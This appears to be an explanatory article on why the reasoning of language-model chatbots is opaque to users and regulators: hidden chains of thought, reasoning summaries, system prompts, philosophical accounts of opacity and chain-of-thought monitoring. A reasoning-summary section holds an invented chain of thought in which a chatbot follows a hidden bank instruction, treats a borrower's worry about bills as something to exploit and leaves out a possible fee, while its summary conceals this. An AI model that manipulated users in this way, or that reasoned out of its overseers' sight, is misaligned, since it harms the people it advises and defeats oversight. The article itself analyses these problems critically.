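# Opacity of language model reasoning to users and regulators

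## How a chatbot produces an answer, and where its reasoning can be found

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a program that answers written questions in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a mathematical system trained on an enormous amount of text to continue a piece of writing. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI systems for work and learning by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. People ask chatbots about symptoms, contracts and money, but they can rarely find out how the system arrived at its answer. This problem, usually called opacity, often affects regulators too.

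A chatbot turns a question into an answer through several layers of computation and text, and different observers can see different layers. What does each observer miss when they cannot see a layer?

### Tokens, weights and the forward pass

A language model handles text as tokens, short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is usually several. The model uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the end and feeds the longer text back into the model. A long answer takes hundreds or thousands of these rounds.

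The computation happens in a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength, and a large model has many billions of weights. The weights stay fixed while people use the model, so they are the same for every customer and every question. As a customer's text passes through the layers, the network computes other numbers, called activations, which depend on that text. One run through the network, from the input text to a single next token, is called a forward pass.

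Most leading models are transformers, a design in which each layer can use the numbers that lower layers computed for earlier tokens. This mechanism, called attention, lets the model connect "the second one" at the end of a message with a loan the user described at the beginning.

### Learning by prediction and by reward

The developer's software, rather than a person, sets the model's weights during training. In the first stage, pre-training, the software runs the model on a passage of real text, compares its prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not yet answer questions reliably. Given an exam question, for example, it may produce another question instead of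 an answer, because exam papers often list questions one after another.

In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model produces an output, the output receives a score (the reward), and the software adjusts the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. In one version, the scores come from people's judgements of which answers they prefer. In another, a program checks whether a number matches the known solution or whether code passes its tests. The second version, which works only where such a check exists, produced today's reasoning models.

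### What a reasoning model adds

The *International AI Safety Report* contains a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered immediately gave a sugar cube as its answer, then interpreted each line to fit. A reasoning model first wrote out what each line might mean, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and then chose the coffee bean.

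The text that the second model wrote before answering is its chain of thought, which a model writes for itself and uses as working memory. A reasoning model is one trained to write such text. Users of older chatbots could get something similar by adding "think step by step" to a question. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) distinguishes the two. Text elicited this way has to meet the same standards of helpfulness and harmlessness as any other output, whereas the training of a reasoning model does not penalise the chain of thought for its content and favours whatever text leads to a good final answer.

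The Chinese company DeepSeek published the procedure in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question in mathematics, programming or logic, an early version of its model wrote 16 attempts, with the reasoning between one pair of markers and the answer between another. A program gave points for a correct final answer and for proper use of the markers. It gave none for the quality of the reasoning. The software then compared each attempt's reward *r* with the rewards of the whole group:

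*advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation*

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0 (ignoring the points for format), each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training raised the probability of the whole text of each attempt with a positive advantage, including its reasoning, and lowered the probability of the others.

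During training, the model's average score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning also grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, although DeepSeek did not reward length. One intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait" partway through some algebra and started the problem again. The reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the model it released as R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, even though this slightly reduced performance.

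Writing out steps helps because a forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps it can perform. Information moves upward through those layers, and the top layer's output can get back to the bottom only as a written token, which the next forward pass takes in. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that in a transformer any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must pass through the chain of thought at some point, though shorter calculations need not.

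How much computation a model does before producing each token depends on its design. In September 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. The reported technique, "recurrent depth", generally means running the numbers through the same layers several times before producing a token. OpenAI's chief scientist responded that the company remained committed to an interpretable chain of thought, according to *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026).

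### One question in four layers

In a hypothetical case, a borrower gives a chatbot the terms of two $10,000 loans and asks which to take. Loan A charges 8% a year over three years, and loan B charges 6% over five. Loan B has the lower rate and the lower monthly payment, $193 against $313. But because loan B lasts longer, the borrower would pay about $1,600 in interest on it, compared with about $1,281 on loan A.

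The first layer is the activations, the long lists of numbers that the model computes for every token as the question passes through the network. These numbers link 6% with loan B and 8% with loan A. They may also encode a leaning towards one loan before the model has written a word. An engineer who printed them would see only columns of decimals. Larger models do more computation for each token, and OpenAI pointed out that this gives them more opportunity to reason in activations instead of in text.

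The raw chain of thought comes next. It is the text exactly as the model generates it. In the loan example, the model might calculate the payment on loan A, make a mistake, start over, calculate loan B, find that the loan with the lower rate has the higher total cost, and consider whether the borrower can afford $313 a month. This text can be anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens long, according to *Reasoning models*, OpenAI's guide for programmers. In one sample from the guide, the customer was billed for all 1,186 tokens the model generated but could not read the 1,024 that were reasoning.

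The reasoning summary is a shortened account of the chain of thought. For the loans, it might be two lines stating that the model compared monthly payments and total interest, with no mention of the slip. At Anthropic, which makes Claude, a different model from the one that answers the question writes the summary. According to Anthropic's technical documentation page *Thinking*, companies that build on Claude can receive either the summary or an empty field. The empty field is the default on its recent models, and no setting returns the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplies a summary only on request. Its guide includes an example in which the model is asked for the capital of France. The six-word answer comes with a paragraph-long summary, in which the model considers adding a hint of the city's charm and decides to be brief.

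The fourth layer is the answer itself: loan A costs about $319 less in interest, provided the borrower can afford the higher payments. Developers have reasons for withholding the raw text, and whether that text accurately describes what shaped the answer is a separate question.

### System prompts

If a bank runs the chatbot, it has probably written a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation and that takes priority over the borrower's messages. The network processes the system prompt as tokens, like the rest of the text, and these tokens are in the input of every forward pass. The model learns in training to give the system prompt priority, but it can fail to do so, particularly in long conversations. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a service whose system prompt asks for healthy recipes. A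 user who types only "What should I cook?" gets healthy dishes and sees no sign of the instruction. A bank could similarly tell its chatbot to present the five-year loan first.

More than one party can write these instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" for resolving conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, the companies that build on its models, and users. Each instruction has a level of authority, and the higher level prevails. As Neumann and colleagues observe, a company further along the chain can add instructions without seeing what others have added, so there may be no single party well placed to know the complete set.

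They also tested whether the position of information changes the output. They gave six commercial models 50 demographic descriptions, such as a religion or a political opinion, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. All six models produced more biased descriptions of demographic groups when the information was in the system prompt. In a second test, on 40 decisions about who should receive a resource, placing the information in the system prompt could also move the models' rankings further from those they gave without any demographic information. The experiment shows that the same fact can have a different effect when it is placed where the user cannot inspect it, though it did not cover commercial instructions like the bank's.

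Companies generally do not publish system prompts, and most platforms instruct their models to conceal them, as *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) notes. Anthropic does publish the default system prompts of its web and mobile apps in its *Release Notes*, but Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, found that it had left out the part covering the model's tools, which was leaked. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but this promise does not cover a bank that builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model.

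### Who can see which layer

Four observers have an interest in how the chatbot produced its answer about the loan. The user is the borrower. The deployer is the company that offers the chatbot to the public, here the bank. The developer is the company that trained the model. The fourth observer is a regulator, or an independent evaluator who tests the system. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is for ChatGPT.

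Deployers can see more of a model's reasoning when they run the model themselves. Most send each question to the developer's computers and get back an answer, with a summary of the reasoning if they ask for one. Others download an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has released, and run it on their own machines, where they can record everything it computes. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide to its own open-weight model, explains how a company that hosts the model can pass along the full reasoning text. OpenAI does not offer this feature with the models it hosts itself.

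A regulator can see only what any customer sees, unless the law requires the developer to disclose more or the developer agrees to. In the European Union, developers that have signed the code of practice for general-purpose AI must send the AI Office a report by the time a model reaches the market. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the report must include five randomly selected samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation.

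| Observer | Activations | Raw chain of thought | Reasoning summary | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | No | Rarely | If the product shows one | Yes |
| Deployer, model on the developer's machines | No | Rarely | Often, on request | Yes |
| Deployer, open-weight model on its own machines | Yes | Yes | If it has one made | Yes |
| Regulator or outside evaluator | By special arrangement | By special arrangement | As a customer | As a customer, plus any samples the developer must supply |
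| Developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entry is "rarely" because some developers have given customers the full text. This let OpenAI compare its own models with three others in its 2025 tests: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a version of DeepSeek R1, and Kimi K2 Thinking from the Chinese company Moonshot. Regulators and evaluators who download and run an open-weight model can see as much as a deployer who does the same. A "yes" under activations means only that someone can record the numbers. Working out from them why the model preferred loan A is a research problem, and Korbak and colleagues judged in 2025 that reliable, practical tools for it would require further breakthroughs.

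## What it means for a system to be opaque

The borrower may be unable to say why the model preferred loan A because they have no access to its inner workings. The developer may have that access and still be unable to explain the preference, because they do not understand how those workings produced it.

A system is opaque to an observer when the observer cannot find the answer to a given question about how the system reached its output, so opacity depends on both the observer and the question. The borrower cannot see the system prompt and so cannot find out whether the bank told the chatbot to put the five-year loan first, but the bank knows because it wrote the prompt. The bank may know no more than the borrower, however, about which figure in the message tipped the model towards loan A. Opacity also has degrees, since one answer might take a minute to find and another might take a specialist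 months.

### Epistemic opacity

Much of the philosophical work on opacity concerns computer simulations, in which a machine performs far more calculations than anyone could follow. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. A short proof stops being opaque to a student who reads it, but a large simulation is essentially opaque to every human.

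Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) restates the idea for present-day AI and adds a time limit, requiring that the person responsible for a decision be able to follow the steps soon enough to use them. Creel argued in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that the real obstacle is the amount there is to read, not the speed of the computation. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer happens too fast to follow, but a programmer can read the logs afterwards unless doing so would take longer than a lifetime. The time limit still matters to a patient who has to decide tonight, though less to an investigator who has a year.

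Humphreys's definition depends on which elements count as relevant, and Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, found this unclear. A scientist who divides a climate simulation into a few large steps, such as the state of the model at each date, may well know the result of every step. If the steps are single additions, it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Either way, the simulation might not count as opaque. Beisbart also rejected the reply that relevance depends on the observer's interests, because a process would then not be opaque to anyone who did not care how it worked. On Beisbart's own account, a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Another solution is to state explicitly which question the system is opaque about. For example, the chatbot is opaque to the borrower about the bank's instructions even if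 the borrower never thinks to ask about them.

Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, noted that writers on AI use "opacity" both for a property of the system and for the situation of the people dealing with it. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argued that some opacity, particularly in machine learning, does not arise from the observer's limitations at all. This is compatible with defining opacity in relation to an observer, just as a rock's mass can be the reason it is too heavy for a particular person to lift.

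### Where opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) describes three sources of opacity in machine learning. A company or government may keep its method secret. The observer may lack the technical skill to understand the system. The system may also be too large and complex for even a skilled observer with full access to understand, because machine learning adjusts a huge number of variables together in a way that does not match how people reason. Burrell never defines opacity itself, as *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* points out, but opacity from scale and complexity is a variant of Humphreys's notion.

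All three sources of opacity affect language models. Companies withhold raw chains of thought and system prompts. A borrower who obtained the model's code would probably be unable to read it. Even the developer's own engineers, who have both access and skill, cannot explain most of what the trained network does. A court can address secrecy by ordering a company to disclose a document, and an expert can address a lay person's lack of skill by explaining it, but neither step helps where the experts themselves do not know. The complexity of a model is also a poor excuse for keeping it from outsiders, because the company's own staff may understand the trained network little better than a well-equipped auditor would.

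Creel asked what a skilled person with access to a system might still fail to know about it, and distinguished three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rule by which the system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is an understanding of how the code carries out that rule, which takes more than being able to read the code. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular run of the system, including the data and hardware used.

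A person can have any one of these without the others. Cosmologists knew the model that two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, were supposed to compute, but they discovered coding errors only by comparing the two packages' results. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope and corrupt its data, and studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal that this had happened on a particular flight.

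Creel wrote before chatbots became common, but the scheme fits them well:

| Level | Developer | User of a chatbot on the developer's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Knows how training works, but mostly not the rule the network learned | Knows at most how training works, if the developer has published it |
| Code | Can trace every operation, but cannot say what most of them contribute | Cannot see it |
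| Single run | Can record all of it | Sees their own messages, the answer and perhaps a summary |

DeepSeek's published training procedure describes how R1 acquired its weights, but not what rule the finished network follows when it compares two loans. Disclosure could help users soonest if it covered individual runs, because someone already has the system prompt and the raw chain of thought as ordinary text.

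### Unpredictability, secrecy and deception

A system can be unpredictable, secret or deceptive without being opaque, although people often say "opaque" when they mean one of these. Each can also occur without the other two. Nobody can predict the winner of a raffle, but if the organiser draws numbered balls in public, everyone in the room can see how the winner was chosen. A lender may keep its other customers' files secret but publish its scoring rule, so that a rejected applicant can work out exactly why the application failed. A hotel's website might deceive visitors by always displaying the message "only two rooms left", but anyone who opens the page's source code can see that the number never changes.

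A system can also be opaque without being unpredictable, secret or deceptive. Suppose a laboratory publishes every detail of a neural network that identifies fossil pollen and gives the same correct label every time. Even then, no one may be able to say which features of a grain determine its label. A chatbot's answers vary because it chooses randomly among likely tokens. An engineer can make the answers more repeatable by switching off this randomness, but that does not make them easier to explain.

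### Four hard cases

Anyone can download every number in an open-weight model, but why its output favoured loan A remains opaque, even to an expert. A typical model with 10 billion weights needs roughly 10 billion multiplications to produce one token, which would take a person more than 300 years at one multiplication a second without a break. That person would still not know why the model produced that token. As Creel observed of neural networks in general, tracing every unit does not show how much each one contributed to the result. The model is transparent on some other questions. A regulator with access to the bank's computers can check whether the bank is running the model as the developer released it, and can read the exact probability of each token.

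A simple formula that a bank keeps as a trade secret is the reverse case. Suppose the bank computes

*score = 600 + 10 × (years at current address) − 40 × (missed payments)*

and refuses anyone who scores below 620. An applicant with five years at one address and one missed payment scores 610. The applicant cannot find out that the missed payment made the difference, though a clerk at the bank could explain it in seconds. This is real opacity for the applicant, and publishing one line would end it. Even without publication, an outsider who knew which two facts counted could recover all three numbers by submitting three well-chosen invented applications, if the bank returned the scores. A language model has far too many weights for anyone to recover them from a few answers.

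Some systems explain themselves fluently but wrongly. Creel discussed a program called LIME, which explains a medical system's diagnosis by fitting a second, much simpler model to the diagnoses that the system gives for similar patients. The doctor sees a short list of reasons for diagnosing flu, such as sneezing, headache and no fatigue. The original system makes no such list and instead weighs hundreds or thousands of small factors. Creel still counted LIME as a gain in transparency, because the list correctly identifies features that mattered to the decision. A chatbot's explanation may not even do that. If a bank has told its chatbot to favour loan B, and the chatbot says it recommends loan B because the lower monthly payment suits the borrower's budget, the borrower will feel well informed and have less reason to keep asking, but the system will remain opaque about the real reason. A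 true explanation would help only if the borrower could check it or had good grounds for trusting it. Experiments are needed to find out how often models' explanations are wrong in this way.

The last case is a doctor who looks at a patient, thinks of pneumonia and cannot say how the idea arose. On that question, the doctor's thinking is opaque to both of them. But the patient probably cares more about whether the diagnosis is right, and the doctor can support it with a chest X-ray. For both people and chatbots, how a conclusion arose is a separate question from what evidence supports it, and people also dispute whether good test results can make up for a missing explanation. Still, if experts can be opaque to themselves, it is less obvious why anyone should demand more of a machine.

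### What people know about their own reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often cannot report what influenced their judgements but readily give reasons anyway. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had any effect.

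In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word-association task. Students who had learned the pair "ocean–moon", for example, were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the frequency of the expected answers doubled, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered nearly all the pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, such as that their mother used Tide. When asked specifically about the pairs, about a third agreed that the words had probably affected their answers. For some words, however, far more students reported being influenced than could actually have been.

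Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. Participants had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at the same time. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and typically within 45 seconds they thought of attaching a weight and making a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. Some participants had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which did not help anyone solve the problem. All of them credited the twirling and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

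Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour by asking what would plausibly cause it. These explanations are therefore correct when the real cause is noticeable and seems plausible. An outside observer with the same general ideas about what causes behaviour could often give the same explanation.

Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people turned out no better than the participants' reports. Their studies therefore show that sincere and confident explanations can be wrong, but not how often they are wrong in ordinary life. The four pairs of stockings were also identical, so participants had no true difference in quality to report. Critics have objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that some of their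 statistical tests were unsuitable. But the general idea has lasted. *Self-Knowledge*, a later review by Wilson and Dunn, lists perception, personality and attitudes among the areas where much of the mind is inaccessible to consciousness.

### The double-standard argument

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) uses evidence of this kind to argue that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard. A loan officer may decide largely on a first impression of how well dressed the applicant is, then sincerely cite the applicant's finances. Nobody asks the officer for a record of their brain activity. Yet in 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords called it unacceptable to deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions, even if this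 meant delaying the use of neural networks.

Zerilli and colleagues objected to explanations in terms of a system's internal machinery, not to a right to explanation itself. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, her friends need only that reason, and a list of the states of her neurons would not help them. Zerilli and colleagues argued that machfine decisions should also be explained at the level of reasons. According to Young (2022), Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues have suggested that people ask for more explanation from machines than from people because they wrongly believe they understand how other people make decisions.

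Zerilli and colleagues' argument works well against a rule that would require a complete account of a network's workings for every decision, since no judge could give such an account of their own decisions either. It is weaker as a defence of chatbots, because they were writing about systems that scored prisoners or borrowers, where it was hard to produce any reason a person could understand. A chatbot produces such reasons easily, whether or not they had anything to do with its answer.

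In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill argued that even if machines can be as transparent as people, the processes that stay hidden are different. The hidden processes in human minds evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone, so people have long experience of where they lead. A loan officer who prefers smartly dressed applicants is unfair, but in a familiar way that an auditor knows to look for. AI systems change quickly and come from varied data and goals, and they may discriminate in ways that nobody has thought to check. Hill also described human processes as safe, which overstates the case. The argument from familiarity is stronger, but it depends on how much a given model differs from people, which is hard to find out. Hill accepted that the difference might disappear if there were only one kind of AI that changed slowly and was as predictable as people after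 long observation.

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, argued that giving a reason can make a person's later decisions more predictable, even if the reason was a poor account of the first one. A manager who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience will tend to apply the same test to the next applicant, partly because others now expect it. Peters argued that AI explanation systems lack this effect, and claimed only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent as a result. The contrast is slightly weaker for chatbots, because a reason that a chatbot has given stays in the conversation and can influence its later answers there. But giving the reason does not change the model's weights, so it does not commit the model to applying the same reason with the next customer.

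Human decision-makers also work within institutions. Peters cites Maclure's argument that legal norms and social checks can compensate for the limits of individual minds. A lawyer can cross-examine a doctor about a diagnosis, compare the testimony with the medical notes and call another doctor to contradict it. A negligent doctor may have to pay damages or lose the right to practise. Anyone can question a chatbot for as long as they like, but the model has no licence or money to lose if its answers are false. Any liability has to fall on the bank or the developer, and perhaps neither knows why the model answered as it did.

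Scale also matters because every conversation with a given version of a model runs on the same weights. A flaw that leads to bad advice in one conversation in a thousand will affect 10,000 out of ten million. A doctor's mistaken habit harms only that doctor's patients, and a second doctor may not share it, but asking the same model again is a poor substitute for a second opinion. Identical copies also make a model easier to investigate than a person. A tester can submit the same loan application a thousand times and change only the applicant's name, which would be impossible with a loan officer, and the developer can then correct the flaw for everyone. But the tester has to guess which detail to change, and this is harder when nobody knows what the model's answers depend on.

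## Written reasoning that users do not see

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, it hid the raw chain of thought from users. The text was in ordinary language, and no technical obstacle prevented OpenAI from displaying it next to the answer. A company that hides reasoning in this way does so by choice and could reverse that choice at any time.

### OpenAI's reasons and DeepSeek's alternative

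OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) presented the hidden text mainly as a way to monitor the model. If the chain of thought is legible (a person can follow it) and faithful (it reports what shaped the answer), the developer can search it for signs of misconduct, such as the model manipulating its user. This works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI chose not to train the chain of thought to follow company policy or to please readers. OpenAI then did not want users to see a chain of thought that lacked this training.

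OpenAI also cited user experience and competitive advantage as reasons for hiding the chain of thought. It acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages. To make up for some of them, it trained the model to repeat useful ideas from the chain of thought in its answer and showed users a summary written by a model. The announcement included o1-preview's chains of thought on several difficult problems, which OpenAI had picked to show how well the model reasoned.

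Programmers who built products on o1 paid for every reasoning token but did not receive even the summary, according to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), an essay from the Social Science Research Council. Willison called this frustrating in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

DeepSeek made the opposite choice with R1 in January 2025 and showed every user the full text of the model's reasoning. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* recounts that the feature was very popular and put pressure on Western developers to follow. The essay named Anthropic as the most open of them because it showed customers the full reasoning. But Anthropic was already changing course, and for its Claude 4 models, released in 2025, it returned a summary instead.

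### What providers show in late 2026

None of the three leading American developers now gives customers the raw reasoning text from the models it hosts. The table shows what a company receives when it builds a product on each model.

| Model | By default | On request | Raw chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 models | Answer | Summary | No |
| Anthropic's recent Claude models | Answer and an empty reasoning field | Summary | No |
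| Google's Gemini 3 models | Answer | Summary, sometimes empty | No |
| Open-weight models such as gpt-oss and DeepSeek R1 | Answer and raw text, unless the host removes it | Depends on the host | Yes, for whoever runs the model |

OpenAI may require a company to verify its identity before it can receive reasoning summaries from the latest models. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide to its current models, lists many new features, but none lets customers see the reasoning itself. Vercel, which relays requests to many developers' models, offers the same summary option for GPT-6 Astra. Gemini returns only the final output by default, according to Google's *Gemini thinking*. By contrast, OpenAI asks hosts of its open-weight model gpt-oss to return the raw reasoning text unless a request excludes it.

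Anthropic, OpenAI and Google send the customer's software an encrypted version of the reasoning. The software returns it with the next message so that the model can continue from its earlier work. Anthropic's version contains the full reasoning. A bank that builds on Claude may therefore have the complete reasoning behind each loan recommendation on its own computers but not the key to read it.

Asking the chatbot for its reasoning may not help either. Anthropic warns that several recent Claude models may refuse to set out their internal reasoning in the answer. It tells programmers to read the summary instead, but a borrower can see the summary only if the bank displays it.

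### How a summary is made and what it can lose

As a reasoning model works, the provider's software separates the chain of thought from the answer and sends the chain of thought to another model, typically a cheaper and less capable one, to summarize. At Anthropic, the reasoning model never receives the summary, so it cannot correct mistakes in it.

Summaries can also appear in instalments while the model is still reasoning, an option that Google describes as "rolling" summaries. Each instalment is written before the reasoning is finished, so it cannot reflect which early remarks will turn out to matter. Sometimes no summary appears. In the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, OpenAI staff confirmed that this was expected behaviour for the o3 model under some conditions, particularly when a programmer had given the model tools.

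Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning. Customers cannot check this because they cannot read the original reasoning. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) compared the summaries with the original reasoning for Claude models on problems from a mathematics competition and found that the summaries were about a fifth as long. One summary covered only the closing remarks about how to format the answer and contained no mathematics.

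A summary can mislead even when every sentence in it is accurate. Suppose the borrower has said they can pay up to $350 a month but worry about bills, and the bank has used the system prompt to instruct the chatbot to favour the five-year loan. Both texts below are invented.

| Raw chain of thought | Summary |
|---|---|
| Instructions say favour the five-year loan, so the answer is B. Need reasons. B is 6%, $193 a month. A is 8%, $313 a month. Total interest: A $1,281, B $1,600. So A is $319 cheaper, and they can afford it, they said up to $350. Could I recommend A and mention the higher payment? No, instructions. They're worried about bills, so open with the monthly payment. Is there a fee for repaying B early? Terms don't say. Leave it out. | The model compared the interest rate, monthly payment and total interest of each loan. It found that loan B has the lower rate and costs $193 a month,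 against $313 for loan A. It took account of the borrower's worry about monthly bills. It recommended loan B. |

In the raw text, the model starts with the recommendation and then looks for reasons. The summary puts the comparison first, so a reader will assume that it led to the recommendation. The summary also omits the doubt about an early repayment fee and the option of recommending loan A. The raw text treats the borrower's worry about bills as something to exploit, but the summary makes it look like something the model tried to help with.

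The summary also leaves out the bank's instruction, so the borrower doesn't see the one line that explains the recommendation. A summariser might drop it to save space, or a provider might want it left out to keep the bank's system prompt confidential.

A summary can be written in a style that makes it easy to mistake for the raw chain of thought. In Google's documentation, a sample summary of a model solving x² + 4x + 4 = 0 is in the first person and includes the remark "My gut tells me to try factoring". Google also tells developers there that they can view the "full thinking process" in its Agent Studio, but later describes what they see as abbreviated.

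### The case for withholding the text

The commercial argument concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. A rival could send the larger model many thousands of questions, save the text it produces, and train the smaller model to predict that text token by token. The smaller model would then pick up some of what the larger one learned through expensive reinforcement learning. The chain of thought is especially valuable for this because it contains every calculation needed to answer the loan question, while the answer alone shows only that loan A costs $319 less.

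DeepSeek described distillation in its R1 paper, and OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models to create R1, according to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*. If the accusation is true, hiding the chain of thought did not prevent the copying, though it may have made it harder. A rival needs reasoning in bulk to copy a model, so a developer could show a borrower who disputes a recommendation the one text they need without revealing much to rivals.

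Developers also cite safety. A model might work through the details of a dangerous request before declining it, and its chain of thought would then contain details that the answer leaves out. In 2025, OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gave safety as the reason for showing only summaries, and Anthropic refers to "preventing misuse" without specifying the misuse. But Anthropic's system can encrypt only the parts of the reasoning that it withholds for safety, so the risk of revealing dangerous passages is a weak reason to hide reasoning about an ordinary loan.

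Raw reasoning can also be hard to read. *What Is Reasoning*, a programmer's essay from August 2026, criticizes hidden reasoning but concedes that the text from open-weight models can be long and confusing, which is probably a good reason to keep it separate from what users normally see. This supports showing a summary first, but it does not justify preventing users from opening the longer text if they want it.

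The strongest reason for hiding a model's reasoning, which OpenAI emphasised in 2024, is that if customers and journalists could read every chain of thought, a developer would be tempted to train away the embarrassing parts. The text would then be less useful as evidence of what the model was doing. DeepSeek trained R1's reasoning to suit its readers in a mild way, by rewarding the model for keeping to one language. Later experiments have applied stronger pressure to the reasoning to test how much this distorts it.

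This argument depends on the developer reading the hidden text and acting on what it finds. OpenAI does monitor its current models. Its systems check GPT-6 Astra for misalignment (behaviour its developers did not intend), and it describes preserving its ability to monitor the chain of thought as a core research goal. Users have to take it on trust that this monitoring protects them as well as the company. In the loan example, a developer's monitor might not raise an alert, because the chatbot was following a paying customer's instructions.

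### The case for showing it

Users sometimes have information that monitors lack. Suppose the chain of thought contains the sentence "the applicant has a temporary contract", but the borrower's job became permanent in March. OpenAI's monitor can check for deception but has no record of the borrower's job. The borrower would spot the mistake immediately and could ask the bank to reconsider. No one else could correct it, and a summary that mentioned only "employment status" would not reveal it to the borrower.

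Developers accept a version of this argument for their business customers. Google advises programmers who get an unexpected response to use the summary to see how the model broke down the task, and then correct the response. A patient or borrower who gets a surprising answer has the same need and often has more at stake.

Independent researchers need the raw text because summaries alone cannot show them whether a model's reasoning predicts harmful behaviour or whether the summaries are accurate. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* proposed giving full reasoning to businesses that use AI in critical applications and enough data to safety researchers, while letting developers show most people less. This would also limit the risk of distillation, but someone borrowing from a bank that uses the model would still depend on the bank to read the reasoning for them.

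### Do people who see the reasoning catch more errors?

The case for showing reasoning is weaker if people cannot use it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with high school graduates, who judged answers to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but generally not enough to solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

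Palod and colleagues randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw R1's raw chain of thought, a summary of it written by another model, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it. The measure of misplaced trust was

*false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted*

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgements |
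|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 47% | 54% |
| Reasoning summary | 65% | 52% | 44% | 56% |
| Raw chain of thought | 76% | 55% | 42% | 60% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 44% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 41% | 60% |

The percentages of wrong answers accepted can be calculated from the published accuracy figures, because half of the answers were wrong. Palod and colleagues' conclusion that raw reasoning persuades people without informing them is stronger than their results support. People who saw the raw reasoning made better judgements overall than people who saw only the answer, because they accepted many more right answers and about the same proportion of wrong ones. But the reasoning did not help them reject errors, and they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Only the group that saw arguments on both sides accepted fewer than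 half.

The summary, the form providers actually offer, made little difference. However, each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the gap between 53% and 47% amounts to roughly six judgements and could be due to chance. Half of the answers were wrong, which is far more than people would tolerate from a product they used every day. Readers may be less alert to errors when errors are rarer.

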